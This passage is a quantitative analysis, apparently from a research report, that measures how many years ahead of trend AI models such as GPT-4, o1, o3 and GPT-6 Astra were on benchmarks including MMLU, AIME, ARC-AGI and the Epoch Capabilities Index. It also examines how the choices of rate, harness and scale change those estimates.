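| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds (0.60 minutes) | not measured |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |

The first three horizons curve upwards, so AI Impacts' rules call for logarithms. From GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 took 3.08 years:

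prior rate = (ln 0.60 − ln 0.04) / 3.08 = 0.88 a year

discontinuity = (ln 5.4 − ln 0.60) / 0.88 − 1.0 = 1.5 years

The prior rate equals a doubling every nine and a half months. GPT-4's horizon was nine times GPT-3.5's, or a little over three doublings, which took twelve months instead of the thirty expected at the prior rate. With the 2026 value of 3.5 minutes, the discontinuity is 1.0 year. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of METR's method, puts GPT-4 at 4 minutes, which would make it 1.2 years early.

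| Earlier rate used | GPT-4 at 5.4 minutes | GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 | 1.5 years | 1.0 |
| The same, with GPT-2 dated to its full release in November 2019 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| A doubling every 207 days, the trend that Kwa and colleagues fitted to 2019–2025 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The last row gives less than a year because the fitted trend includes GPT-4 and the faster progress that followed. That rate is reasonable for judging how unusual GPT-4 looks in hindsight, but nobody could have used it in 2023. To be ten years ahead at the rate from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 would have needed a horizon of about 160 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work. On a linear trend, it would have been 25 years ahead with the original value and 15 with the newer one, so the result depends heavily on using logarithms.

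### How solid are the early horizons?

The older models failed nearly all of METR's original tasks, which take people at least a minute, so Kwa and colleagues wrote 66 shorter ones. Each is a single step that takes a person between 1 and 30 seconds. One asks which of four files is a shell script (the answer is "run.sh"). A model that guesses would get this right a quarter of the time, so a horizon of two seconds is hard to interpret. The uncertainty interval for GPT-2's horizon runs from roughly zero to 8 seconds. If the true value was 8 seconds, GPT-4 was 3.4 years ahead of trend, but if it was close to zero, horizons had been growing so fast that GPT-4 was late.

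Those extremes overstate the uncertainty somewhat. Kwa and colleagues point out that errors in the horizons are correlated, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's result, and they trust the slope more than any single value. They also found that the trend for 2023 to 2025, calculated without the short tasks, agreed with the trend since 2019. But the correlation is less reassuring here, since GPT-2's result depends on the short tasks and GPT-4's mostly on the long ones. The models' success rates also jump between the two sets. GPT-3.5's horizon of 36 seconds falls in the gap between the longest short task and the shortest long one, so it is interpolated between two different kinds of test.

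GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were no longer available when METR ran its tests, so METR used newer models that OpenAI advertised as equivalent and gave them the original release dates. The substitute for GPT-3.5 came out six months after GPT-4. If it was better than the original, the true gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was larger than the table shows and the earlier trend was slower than it appears, both of which would make GPT-4's lead look too small.

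Another problem with the 2026 value is that it compares GPT-4 on the new tasks with its predecessors on the old ones. METR didn't retest the first three models, partly because that would have required substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools. If the new tasks would have cut their horizons by 35%, the same as GPT-4's, the ratios between the models would match those on the old tasks and the lead would return to 1.5 years.

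### Record scores on MMLU

MMLU has four options per question, so guessing yields 25%. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the benchmark and reported a score of 43.9% for GPT-3. The record rose to 60.0% with Gopher in December 2021, 67.5% with DeepMind's Chinchilla in March 2022 and 75.2% with Google's Flan-PaLM in October 2022. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports 86.4% for GPT-4. All five scores come from prompts with five worked examples, so the comparison is fairer than many.

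The record rose by 31.3 points in the 2.12 years from September 2020 to Flan-PaLM, and GPT-4 followed 0.4 years later:

prior rate = (75.2 − 43.9) / 2.12 = 14.8 points a year

discontinuity = (86.4 − 75.2) / 14.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 years

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested UnifiedQA, a smaller model trained specifically to answer questions, which beat GPT-3 in 2020 with a score of 48.9%. Starting the trend from that score raises GPT-4's lead to 0.5 years. The choice of interval also makes little difference. GPT-4 was three weeks early at the fastest rate between any two neighbouring scores in this series (Gopher to Chinchilla) and about six months early at the slowest.

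The ceiling matters more, because even a perfect score would have been only 1.3 years ahead of trend. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that human experts would get about 90%, a score that would have been 0.6 years ahead. GPT-4 thus had most of the lead that an expert-level score could have given it. As with AlexNet, it is reasonable to give more weight to gains near the top. Another option is to use the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, which turns the S-shaped curve behind the ECI into a straight line.

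| Version of the MMLU score | GPT-4's discontinuity |
|---|---|
| Percentage right | 0.4 years |
| Log-odds | 0.8 |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 1.2 |
| Reciprocal of the error rate | 2.7 |

The log-odds are probably the best choice, because they allow for a slow start and a slow finish. The reciprocal has no upper limit, so small differences near a perfect score can turn into many years. Some of those differences may come from faulty questions. All four results are well below ten years.

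### The bar exam

GPT-4's best-known results came from exams written for people. On the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers, OpenAI reported 298 points out of 400 for GPT-4 and 213 for GPT-3.5. It estimated that GPT-4 did better than about 90% of candidates and GPT-3.5 better than about 10%. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, argued that the comparison group included many people who had failed before, and put GPT-4 below the 69th percentile of a more typical group. Percentiles depend on who sat the exam, so points are the safer metric for a trend.

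GPT-4 scored 85 points higher than GPT-3.5, a gain made in one year. GPT-3.5's is the only earlier score, so we can't calculate an earlier trend to compare it with. For the gain to count as a ten-year discontinuity, earlier progress would have to have been at most 7.7 points a year. GPT-3 would then have scored at least 199 points in 2020, nearly as many as GPT-3.5.

A single GPT-3 score would give an earlier rate of progress, but not a reliable one. With hypothetical GPT-3 scores of 150 and 200, GPT-4 would have been 1.4 and 10.7 years early, respectively. With the lowest possible score, zero, the earlier rate would have been 119 points a year and GPT-4 would have been three months late. The published results therefore show the size of the gain, but not how many years of progress it represents.

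GPT-4 scored no higher than GPT-3.5 on some exams. Both got 2 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which American students take at the end of secondary school. GPT-4 therefore made no progress on that scale, whatever the earlier trend was.

### A year in the lead

GPT-4 held the highest ECI score for 352 days after its release, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI found that no later model had led for as long. OpenAI's o1 came second with 98 days, and the median lead was about seven weeks. These rankings use scores calculated afterwards and count any higher score as a change of leader. In Epoch AI's later edition of the index, Claude 3 Opus is only 0.3 points above GPT-4, far less than the uncertainty in either score. GPT-4's lead would have lasted longer if a new leader had to be clearly better.

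GPT-4's discontinuity doesn't depend on later records, so it would be the same if a competitor had overtaken GPT-4 within a week. This suits a measure of lost warning time, because someone surprised in March 2023 doesn't get the time back when progress later slows. But it can give a misleading picture of where the field stood a year later. METR's 2026 values for the time horizon are 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4 and 3.6 for the November 2023 version. The trend from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 would have reached 3.5 minutes in March 2024, so by then a planner who had ignored GPT-4 would have been about right again. On METR's original tasks, however, the November version had a horizon of 8.5 minutes, so the pause in progress may partly reflect the choice of tasks.

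The pause makes the next record look earlier, as the long standstill in building heights did for the Eiffel Tower. In April 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo passed Claude 3 Opus by about a point on the ECI. The table shows how early it was, depending on the earlier records and the edition of the index used.

| Earlier records used | Edition of the ECI | GPT-4 Turbo's discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus | Later | 3.2 years |
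| GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus | Earlier | 0.7 years |
| GPT-3.5 to Claude 3 Opus | Earlier | 3 weeks |

The first two results differ so much because the index had gained only 0.3 points over the previous year in one edition and 0.8 in the other. The last row includes both the jump to GPT-4 and the pause, which largely cancel out. It relies on the uncertain score for GPT-3.5, but it is still the most believable of the three, since few people would say that GPT-4 Turbo was years ahead of its time.

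The starting point also matters for the models that came next. Up to June 2024, the record on the later edition rose by 3 points a year measured from GPT-4, but by 11 measured from Claude 3 Opus. The same gain therefore counts as nearly four times as many years of progress if the trend starts at GPT-4 and so includes the pause.

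## How many years of progress did reasoning models deliver on competition mathematics and ARC-AGI?

On ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles, OpenAI's o3 was about 55 years ahead of earlier language models in December 2024, but only 2.4 years ahead of the best earlier systems of any kind. On competition mathematics, o1 was at least 7.8 years ahead if earlier scores had risen in a straight line, and possibly less than a year ahead if they had not. We calculated these figures from published scores using AI Impacts' formula.

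### The AIME

The AIME is a 15-question exam for strong American high-school students and a qualifier for the national mathematics olympiad. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1 on 12 September, compared the new models with GPT-4o on the 2024 exams. OpenAI scored each model on a single attempt and on a majority vote, meaning its most common answer to each question across 64 attempts.

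| Model | One attempt | Majority vote over 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

AI Impacts needs two earlier records, and this comparison has only one. But as on FrontierMath, no score can be below zero. If GPT-4o held the earlier record, the best score can't have risen by more than 9.3 points between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and GPT-4o's in May 2024. With one attempt per question, that gives:

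prior rate ≤ 9.3 / 1.17 = 8.0 points a year

discontinuity ≥ (74.4 − 9.3) / 8.0 − 0.33 = 7.8 years

The same calculation puts o1-preview at least 4.1 years ahead. If both models are scored by majority vote, o1's minimum lead falls to 5.7 years, because GPT-4o's higher score allows for faster earlier progress. It also falls to 5.7 years if GPT-4o scored 12% on one attempt, the figure in the main text of OpenAI's post, rather than the 9.3% in its appendix. That difference of less than three points reduces o1's minimum lead by two years. The lead would also be smaller if another company's model had beaten GPT-4o on the exam before September.

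These minimums hold only if scores rise in a straight line. If GPT-4 would have scored 1%, o1 was 8.8 years early when the trend is measured in percentage points, but nine months early when it is measured in the logarithm of the score. If GPT-4 would have scored 5%, the figures are 17.3 and 3.6 years. A longer series, such as Epoch AI's combined mathematics index, is a better basis for judging progress than one exam with one earlier score.

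### How much came from longer answers?

Taking a majority vote over 64 GPT-4o attempts raises its score by 4.1 points, only about 6% of the gap between its single-attempt score and o1's. But o1 uses far more computation per attempt than GPT-4o because it writes intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI tested o1 at its highest setting for computation per answer, and its charts show accuracy rising smoothly both with more training and with more time spent on each answer.

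ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes the second relationship as log-linear, meaning that each time the computation is multiplied by the same factor, the score rises by a similar number of points. OpenAI gave no score for o1 using as little computation as GPT-4o, so its results don't show how much of the 65-point gain came from better training and how much from longer answers. The two also depend on each other, since training taught o1 to make good use of the extra steps.

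The effect of computation beyond a single attempt is easier to measure. At 8 points a year, the majority vote adds another 1.1 years to o1's lead. OpenAI also had o1 produce 1,000 answers to each question and chose among them with a learned scoring function, which raised its score to 93%. That would put it at least 10.2 years ahead of GPT-4o's single attempt, so o1 passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold with a thousand attempts but not with one. ARC Prize argued that a system with a variable amount of computation has no single objective score, so a comparison has to include the computation used.

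### Two histories of ARC-AGI-1

In an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, the solver sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. François Chollet created the benchmark in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he co-founded, now runs it. The puzzles are hard for programs but easy for people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private ones scored 97% and 98%.

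The ARC-AGI scores come from different sets of puzzles. Contest entries run on a private set that outsiders never see. Commercial language models run on their makers' servers, so testing them on that set would mean sending those companies the private puzzles. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* explains that the organisers added a "semi-private" set to avoid this. Another 400 evaluation puzzles are public and may have been in a model's training data.

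ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported on 20 December that a preview of o3 had solved 75.7% of the 100 semi-private puzzles with six attempts at each, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts. GPT-3's 0% in May 2020 and GPT-4o's 5% in May 2024 set the earlier trend for language models:

prior rate = (5 − 0) / 3.96 = 1.26 points a year

discontinuity = (75.7 − 5) / 1.26 − 0.6 = 55 years

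Using o3's higher score of 87.5% gives 65 years of progress. Someone extrapolating this trend in May 2024 would have expected a language model to reach o3's lower score around 2080.

The trend is not very reliable, because it rests on the five puzzles that GPT-4o solved. If GPT-4o had solved three, o3 would have been 95 years ahead, and if it had solved seven, 38 years. On the public puzzles, where GPT-4o scored 9% and o3 82.8%, the discontinuity is 32 years, assuming that GPT-3 scored zero there too. The choice of starting point matters even more. ARC Prize put GPT-4 "near 0" as well, so nearly all the improvement came in the fourteen months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the trend is measured over those months alone, o3 was 16 years ahead.

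Programs written for the puzzles had done much better than language models. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private set by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) puts the record at around 34% until early 2024. It then gives 55.5% for the highest score in that year's contest, by a team called MindsAI. Some accounts give 53.5% instead, the score of the best team that published its code, as the prize rules required. Dating the two contests to May 2020 and November 2024:

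prior rate = (55.5 − 20) / 4.46 = 8.0 points a year

discontinuity = (75.7 − 55.5) / 8.0 − 0.1 = 2.4 years

o3's higher score, 87.5%, gives a discontinuity of 3.9 years. These figures compare o3's result on the semi-private set with records on the private set. Two days before the o3 announcement, ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported a record of 53.6% on the semi-private set, by a system from Jeremy Berman, a software entrepreneur. Using that as the last record gives 3.0 years for o3's lower score. Even a perfect score would have been only 5.5 years ahead of the trend between the contests, so no system could have been ten years ahead.

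The record for all systems may understate what was possible. ARC Prize mentioned in its o3 announcement that a large ensemble of low-compute contest programs could solve 81% of the private set. If a combined entry counts as a record, o3's 75.7% wasn't a record, and its 87.5% beat the old record by 6.5 points.

AI Impacts' rules favour the history of all systems, because they count the best result known at each date, whatever the method. That history helps predict how soon software of any kind would solve these puzzles. The language-model history is more relevant to someone who wants to know when a general-purpose model will solve them, because a contest program that solves grid puzzles may be useless for anything else. But o3 was not a pure example of a general-purpose model, since OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested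 a version without that training.

### Adding o1 and the released o3

Other language models came out between GPT-4o and o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 14% on the semi-private set in June 2024, and ARC Prize measured o1-preview at 18% in September. The full o1 followed on 5 December. Kowatek's *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* gives 32% as the o1 models' best score.

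The publicly released o3 was also weaker than the preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) found that the version released in April 2025 scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed that this version was a different model, which used less computation per answer and was not directly trained on the puzzles. At the high setting, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, so ARC Prize published no official score for that setting. The table shows how the choice of earlier records affects the result for each version. The last column leaves out the preview.

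| Earlier records used | Preview, 75.7% | Preview, 87.5% | Released o3, 53% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4o | 55 years | 65 years | 37 years |
| GPT-4 (taken as 0%) to GPT-4o | 16 | 19 | 10 |
| GPT-3 to o1-preview | 13 | 16 | 8 |
| GPT-3 to o1 | 6.1 | 7.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o to o1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| All systems, 2020 contest to 2024 contest | 2.4 | 3.9 | not a record |

Among the language-model rows, the one from GPT-4o to o1 is closest to AI Impacts' practice. By December 2024 there had been three consecutive fast steps, enough for the group to measure against the new pace. The row from GPT-3 to GPT-4o leaves those three out. It still fairly describes how far language models as a whole moved between May and December, but it counts all of that movement as o3's.

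If the trend always starts at GPT-3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 7.0 years early, o1-preview 0.9, o1 3.1 and o3 6.1. These leads total 17 years instead of 55, although the total gain in points is the same, because each jump raises the rate used to measure the next one. The total also depends on when companies happened to release models. If OpenAI had shown o3 without first releasing o1, o3 would have been 13 years early and the total would have been 21 years.

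The biggest lead in that list belongs to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which isn't a reasoning model. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, scored 21.2% on the public set of these puzzles, barely above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 21%, and took 4.2 minutes per puzzle compared with Claude's 0.3. On the AIME, however, o1-preview had scored 35 points higher than GPT-4o. ARC Prize explained the difference by saying that o1-preview did well on problems that call for familiar patterns of reasoning but still struggled when it had to put together a new one. That is plausible, and it means we can't infer much about a model's lead on one reasoning benchmark from its lead on another.

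### How much did computation add on ARC-AGI-1?

The o3 preview model scored 11.8 points higher on the same puzzles when it used 172 times as much computation. Those points equal 9.3 years of progress on the language-model trend from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, but only 1.5 years on the trend for all systems. At the prices ARC Prize later applied, the extra computation raised the cost per puzzle from $26 to $4,560, compared with the roughly $5 ARC Prize had paid people.

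Outsiders had already used extra computation to raise the scores of ordinary models. Researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 candidate programs for each puzzle and checked them against the examples. This raised its score on the semi-private set from 5% to 43%, a gain that would have taken 30 years at the rate of progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. Berman had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write up to 500 small programs per puzzle, using the best ones as starting points for new ones, which raised its score from 14% to 53.6%. Both methods also involved skilled design, so computation doesn't account for all of the gains.

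These results make the two histories harder to separate. "Language models alone" means models that answer a plain prompt, and "all systems" also includes those models with a search built around them. Chollet's best guess was that o3 searches through possible chains of reasoning while it works on a puzzle, though he called this speculation. If he was right, a good part of the 55 years comes from comparing a model that uses search with models that don't. Greenblatt and Berman had closed much of that gap months or days earlier, using older models.

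ARC Prize nevertheless saw o3 as a real change, and argued that nobody could have got these results by putting more computation into GPT-4. The earlier record partly supports this. *ARC-AGI-2* reports that developers scaled up language models by a factor of more than 10,000 between 2020 and early 2024, while the best score on the puzzles stayed around 34%. But that increase was in training computation, and Greenblatt's 43% shows that computation at the time of answering could raise scores a lot even for GPT-4o. At its lower setting, o3 beat the best systems of this kind by about 22 points.

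### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in late March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with simple turn-based games. The model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on whether it finishes and on how many actions it needs compared with human players. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

The best score when ARC-AGI-3 launched was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.16% on 24 July. Six weeks later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the new model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that passes the game state to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider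 Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own tools to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and to condense the history when it gets long.

Opus 5's score came from the Standard harness, so 62.7% is the like-for-like figure:

prior rate = (30.16 − 0.50) / 0.33 = 89.5 points a year

discontinuity = (62.7 − 30.16) / 89.5 − 0.11 = 0.25 years, or three months

A score of 99.9% gives a discontinuity of 0.67 years, or eight months. The change of harness therefore adds five months of progress at this rate, more than Astra's three-month lead in the Standard harness. That three-month figure may slightly overstate Astra's lead because ARC Prize had no time to test Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting. When both models were set to "high", Astra scored 54.8% in the Standard harness and was two months ahead.

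ARC Prize described both o3 and Astra as a "step-function" change. Astra beat the previous comparable record by 32.5 points, while the o3 preview, at its lower setting, beat the best contest entry by 20.2. Measured in years of prior progress, however, Astra's lead is a tenth as long as o3's, because scores on ARC-AGI-3 had been rising eleven times as fast as scores on the benchmark used for o3.

#### The records in between

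The March and July scores leave out two records. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a score of 1.5% around the start of June, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% on 9 July. The table measures each record against the average rate from the launch to the previous record.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Score, Standard harness | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | no earlier record |
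| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1 June | 1.5% | only one earlier record |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 7.78% | 13 months |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.16% | 10 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 62.7% | 3 months |

Opus 5 was further ahead of trend than Astra, even though it gained fewer points, because Astra had to beat a trend that already included Opus 5. Three records in a row were early on a straight-line trend, so the straight line is probably wrong. AI Impacts would use logarithms for a series that bends upwards this sharply. On that scale, the record grew so fast between March and July that Astra's 62.7% was almost three weeks late and its 99.9% about a week late. But scores can't keep multiplying as they approach 100%, so the logarithmic trend isn't a sensible forecast for September either. Log-odds, which account for the limits at both 0% and 100%, put the 62.7% Standard result almost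 exactly on time and the 99.9% result between five and six months early.

The early scores are also not fully comparable with the later ones. When ARC Prize tested Opus 4.8, it changed the instructions to explicitly invite models to carry information forward, and it didn't retest the six earlier models because of the cost. The change in instructions matters little for the straight-line result, because Astra's lead would still have been three months if Opus 4.6 had scored 1% with the new instructions.

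#### Which harness should count?

OpenAI had raised the question before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the model's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that tests should use the settings its customers get. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without company-specific settings keeps the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

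Both harnesses are reasonable, but they suit different purposes. The Provider Adapter better shows what customers can do with Astra. A trend requires earlier scores from the same kind of test, and there are hardly any. The only earlier result with similar tools is OpenAI's own 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, on the easier public games. If we treat that as the earlier record and assume that no model scored below zero in March, Astra's 99.9% was at least four months early on a straight line. The eight-month figure compares a score from one harness with a trend from another, so part of it comes from the change of harness.

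TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. This comparison is worse because it mixes the two harnesses and skips Opus 5, which had already raised the record to 30.16%. Converted into years, the comparison would make Astra three and a half years early.

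The choice of harness can affect a model's score more than its reasoning setting does. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The higher score also cost less, about $23,000 compared with $26,000. On the AIME and ARC-AGI-1, a given model had scored higher when it used more computation. Here Astra scored higher with less computation because it no longer had to work out the game again after every move.

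#### Results since September

The top score on ARC-AGI-3 can no longer jump, at least with the providers' own tools. ARC Prize's *Results*, which runs to 20 November 2026, lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November. The list doesn't name the harness, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result, not the Standard one. GPT-6.2 improved on GPT-6 by 0.05 points, which is about two hours of progress at the average rate from March to September, but it came eleven weeks after the previous record.

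The same problem had already affected Astra's result on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the original puzzles. The released o3 scored 2.9% there in April 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 92.5% by July 2026, a rise of 73 points a year. Astra's 95.0% in September was six weeks behind that trend, and even a perfect score would have been more than two weeks behind.

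## How much does the answer depend on the assumed rate and curve?

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's o1-preview was 1.7 years ahead of trend at one defensible rate of earlier progress and about three months ahead at another. For the steamship *Great Eastern*, the answer ranges from 11 years to nearly 1,800, depending on the curve.

### One jump at six rates

Scores on the index shift slightly between editions, so the main calculation here uses only the edition of 1 September 2026. In that edition, Epoch AI gives GPT-4 126.19 points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130.00 and o1-preview 135.77. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 1.27 years after GPT-4, and o1-preview followed twelve weeks later. By AI Impacts' formula:

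prior rate = (130.00 − 126.19) / 1.27 = 3.0 points a year

discontinuity = (135.77 − 130.00) / 3.0 − 0.23 = 1.7 years

The table keeps the jump fixed and changes only the rate. We calculated the discontinuities and the first two rates. The other four rates are from Epoch AI.

| Points a year | Records behind the rate | Uses data from after the release? | Discontinuity | Range over o1-preview's 90% interval |
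|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 1.7 years | 0.5 to 2.9 |
| 11.4 | Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 0.3 | 0.0 to 0.6 |
| 6 | Non-reasoning models to February 2025 | yes | 0.7 | 0.1 to 1.3 |
| 8 | Models before April 2024 | in part | 0.5 | 0.0 to 0.9 |
| 14 | Reasoning models from September 2024 | yes | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.4 |
| 15 | Models after April 2024 | yes | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.4 |

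AI Impacts calculates the prior rate from records that came before the one it is judging, which rules out most of Epoch AI's rates. The 6-point line runs up to GPT-4.5, released five months after o1-preview, and the 14-point line starts on the day o1-preview came out. The 8- and 15-point rates come from an earlier study, in which Epoch AI found that progress sped up by 90% in April 2024. Nobody could have known that in September 2024, because the study used models released up to December 2025.

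That leaves rates of 3.0 and 11.4 points a year, and AI Impacts' rules don't clearly support using 3.0, which gives the larger discontinuity. Between February and June 2024, three records in a row rose at a pace of 10 to 13 points a year. AI Impacts starts a new trend after a run like that, which would make o1-preview about three months early. But each of those steps was worth little more than a point, far less than the uncertainty in any of the scores, so a cautious researcher might keep the longer trend. o1-preview's central score was early at all six rates, because a gain of 5.77 points in twelve weeks is a pace of 25 points a year.

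The error bars matter as much as the choice of rate. The last column of the table comes from o1-preview's 90% interval, 132.21 to 139.26. GPT-4's interval, 120.78 to 130.06, affects the result more because GPT-4's score sets the prior rate. At the bottom of that interval, the rate is 7.3 points a year and o1-preview was 0.6 years early. At the top, GPT-4 was already slightly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so there was no earlier progress to extrapolate. o1-preview would pass the ten-year threshold if GPT-4's true score were between about 129.3 and 130, which is unlikely but within the index's margin of error.

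### The last record or the trend line

AI Impacts measures from the last record. A chart with a fitted line invites a different calculation, which converts a model's height above the line into years. The two calculations agree only if the last record was itself on the line. With the line's slope as the prior rate, they are related as follows:

lead over the last record's pace = new record's lead over the line − last record's lead over the line

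Comparing a model with the previous record and comparing it with a trend line can give opposite answers about whether it was early or late. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 162.48, 0.77 points above the previous record. At 14 points a year, that gain should have taken about three weeks, but it took nearly seven, so the model was four weeks late. Yet it was also 0.53 points above Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, which made it two weeks early. The results differ because the previous record-holder, GPT-5.5 Pro, was six weeks ahead of the line, and Fable 5 kept only two weeks of that lead. Fable 5's error bars are several points wide, so this example only illustrates the arithmetic.

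On its release date, o1-preview was six months ahead of the line for non-reasoning models, which then stood at about 132.6. Measured from the last record at the same slope, it was eight months ahead, because that record, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was two months behind the line. The lead grows to 2.9 years if the line includes only the five records a forecaster could have seen at the time. That line rises by just 2.3 points a year, because GPT-4 led for almost a year before the pace picked up.

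The gap to the last record better measures what one release added, while distance from the line shows how far the whole field has moved from an old forecast. Adding up distances from the line over several releases can count the same jump more than once, because a single jump can leave every later model above the line.

### Records that arrive close together

DeepMind announced its language model Gopher in December 2021, eighteen months after OpenAI published GPT-3. In *DeepMind's Gopher more powerful than GPT-3*, an online discussion from that month, one participant pointed out that DeepMind had trained Gopher a year earlier. GPT-3's training data ran to October 2019 and its paper appeared in May 2020, so the two training runs might have been only seven months apart. The participant thought that if the gap was small, Gopher looked like a substantial discontinuity in training efficiency.

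Someone asked in reply whether two models trained at the same time, one better than the other, would count as infinitely fast progress. The first participant said no, because a discontinuity is a large departure from the earlier trend. AI Impacts' formula supports this answer. As the time since the last record shrinks to zero, the rate of progress between the two models goes to infinity, but the discontinuity only rises to the gain divided by the prior rate. If the prior rate is 2 points a year, a 10-point gain is a discontinuity of at most five years, however recent the last record is.

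The question still exposed a weakness in the measure. Which model gets the credit depends on the order of release, and that order can depend on a company's marketing calendar. According to another comment in the discussion, GPT-3 would never have held the record if DeepMind had released Gopher a day before it.

The size of o1-preview's discontinuity depends partly on when Google released a competing model. Twelve days after o1-preview came out, Google released a new version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that scores 132.69 on the index. It set no record because o1-preview had already scored higher. If Google had released it 13 days earlier, on 11 September, the previous record would have been 132.69, the prior rate 4.3 points a year, and o1-preview's discontinuity 0.7 years instead of 1.7, even though o1-preview itself would have been the same.

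An earlier edition of the index has this problem. It lists Gemini 1.5 Pro once, with 132.32 points and a date in May 2024. The later edition splits that entry into a May version with 127.17 points and a much better September version, so the old entry apparently combined the later model's ability with the earlier model's date. The discontinuity for o1-preview is 0.2 years if the old entry is counted as the previous record and 1.4 years if it is left out.

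Records set close together distort the result more when they are used to calculate the prior rate. If two companies post scores of 50 and 56 a day apart, the rate between them is about 2,190 points a year, and almost any later record will look late. OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview on the same day, and o1-mini scored 0.87 points higher, so the rate between them is infinite. A sensible remedy is to treat releases within a few weeks of each other as one record, take the best score, and measure both the gain and the rate from the records before them. For September 2024, this makes o1-mini the record, and it arrived 2.0 years early at the prior rate of 3.0 points a year.

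### What the vertical axis does

The answer depends on the scale used to measure accuracy as well as the assumed rate. A researcher can plot accuracy as a percentage or as log-odds. This choice doesn't affect when past records were set. If the best score reached 70% in one year and 80% in the next, those dates are the same on either scale. But a new record lies beyond the past data, so its distance from the last record, in years of prior progress, depends on which scale the researcher uses to extend the trend.

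The table shows two invented tests, each with one record a year.

| | Two earlier records | New record | Discontinuity, percentage points | Discontinuity, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard test | 2%, 10% | 30% | 1.5 years | −0.2 (late) |
| Easy test | 70%, 80% | 95% | 0.5 | 1.9 |

The model that took the hard test made the more impressive jump in percentage points, but in log-odds it was slightly late and the jump on the easy test was larger. The records can't show which scale is right. A researcher could even leave the axis unchanged up to 80%, stretch only the part above it, and get any positive number of years of progress for the step to 95%.

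A trend that is straight on one axis is curved on another, so choosing a curve is the same decision as choosing an axis. AI Impacts' two default curves are therefore in effect two choices of axis.

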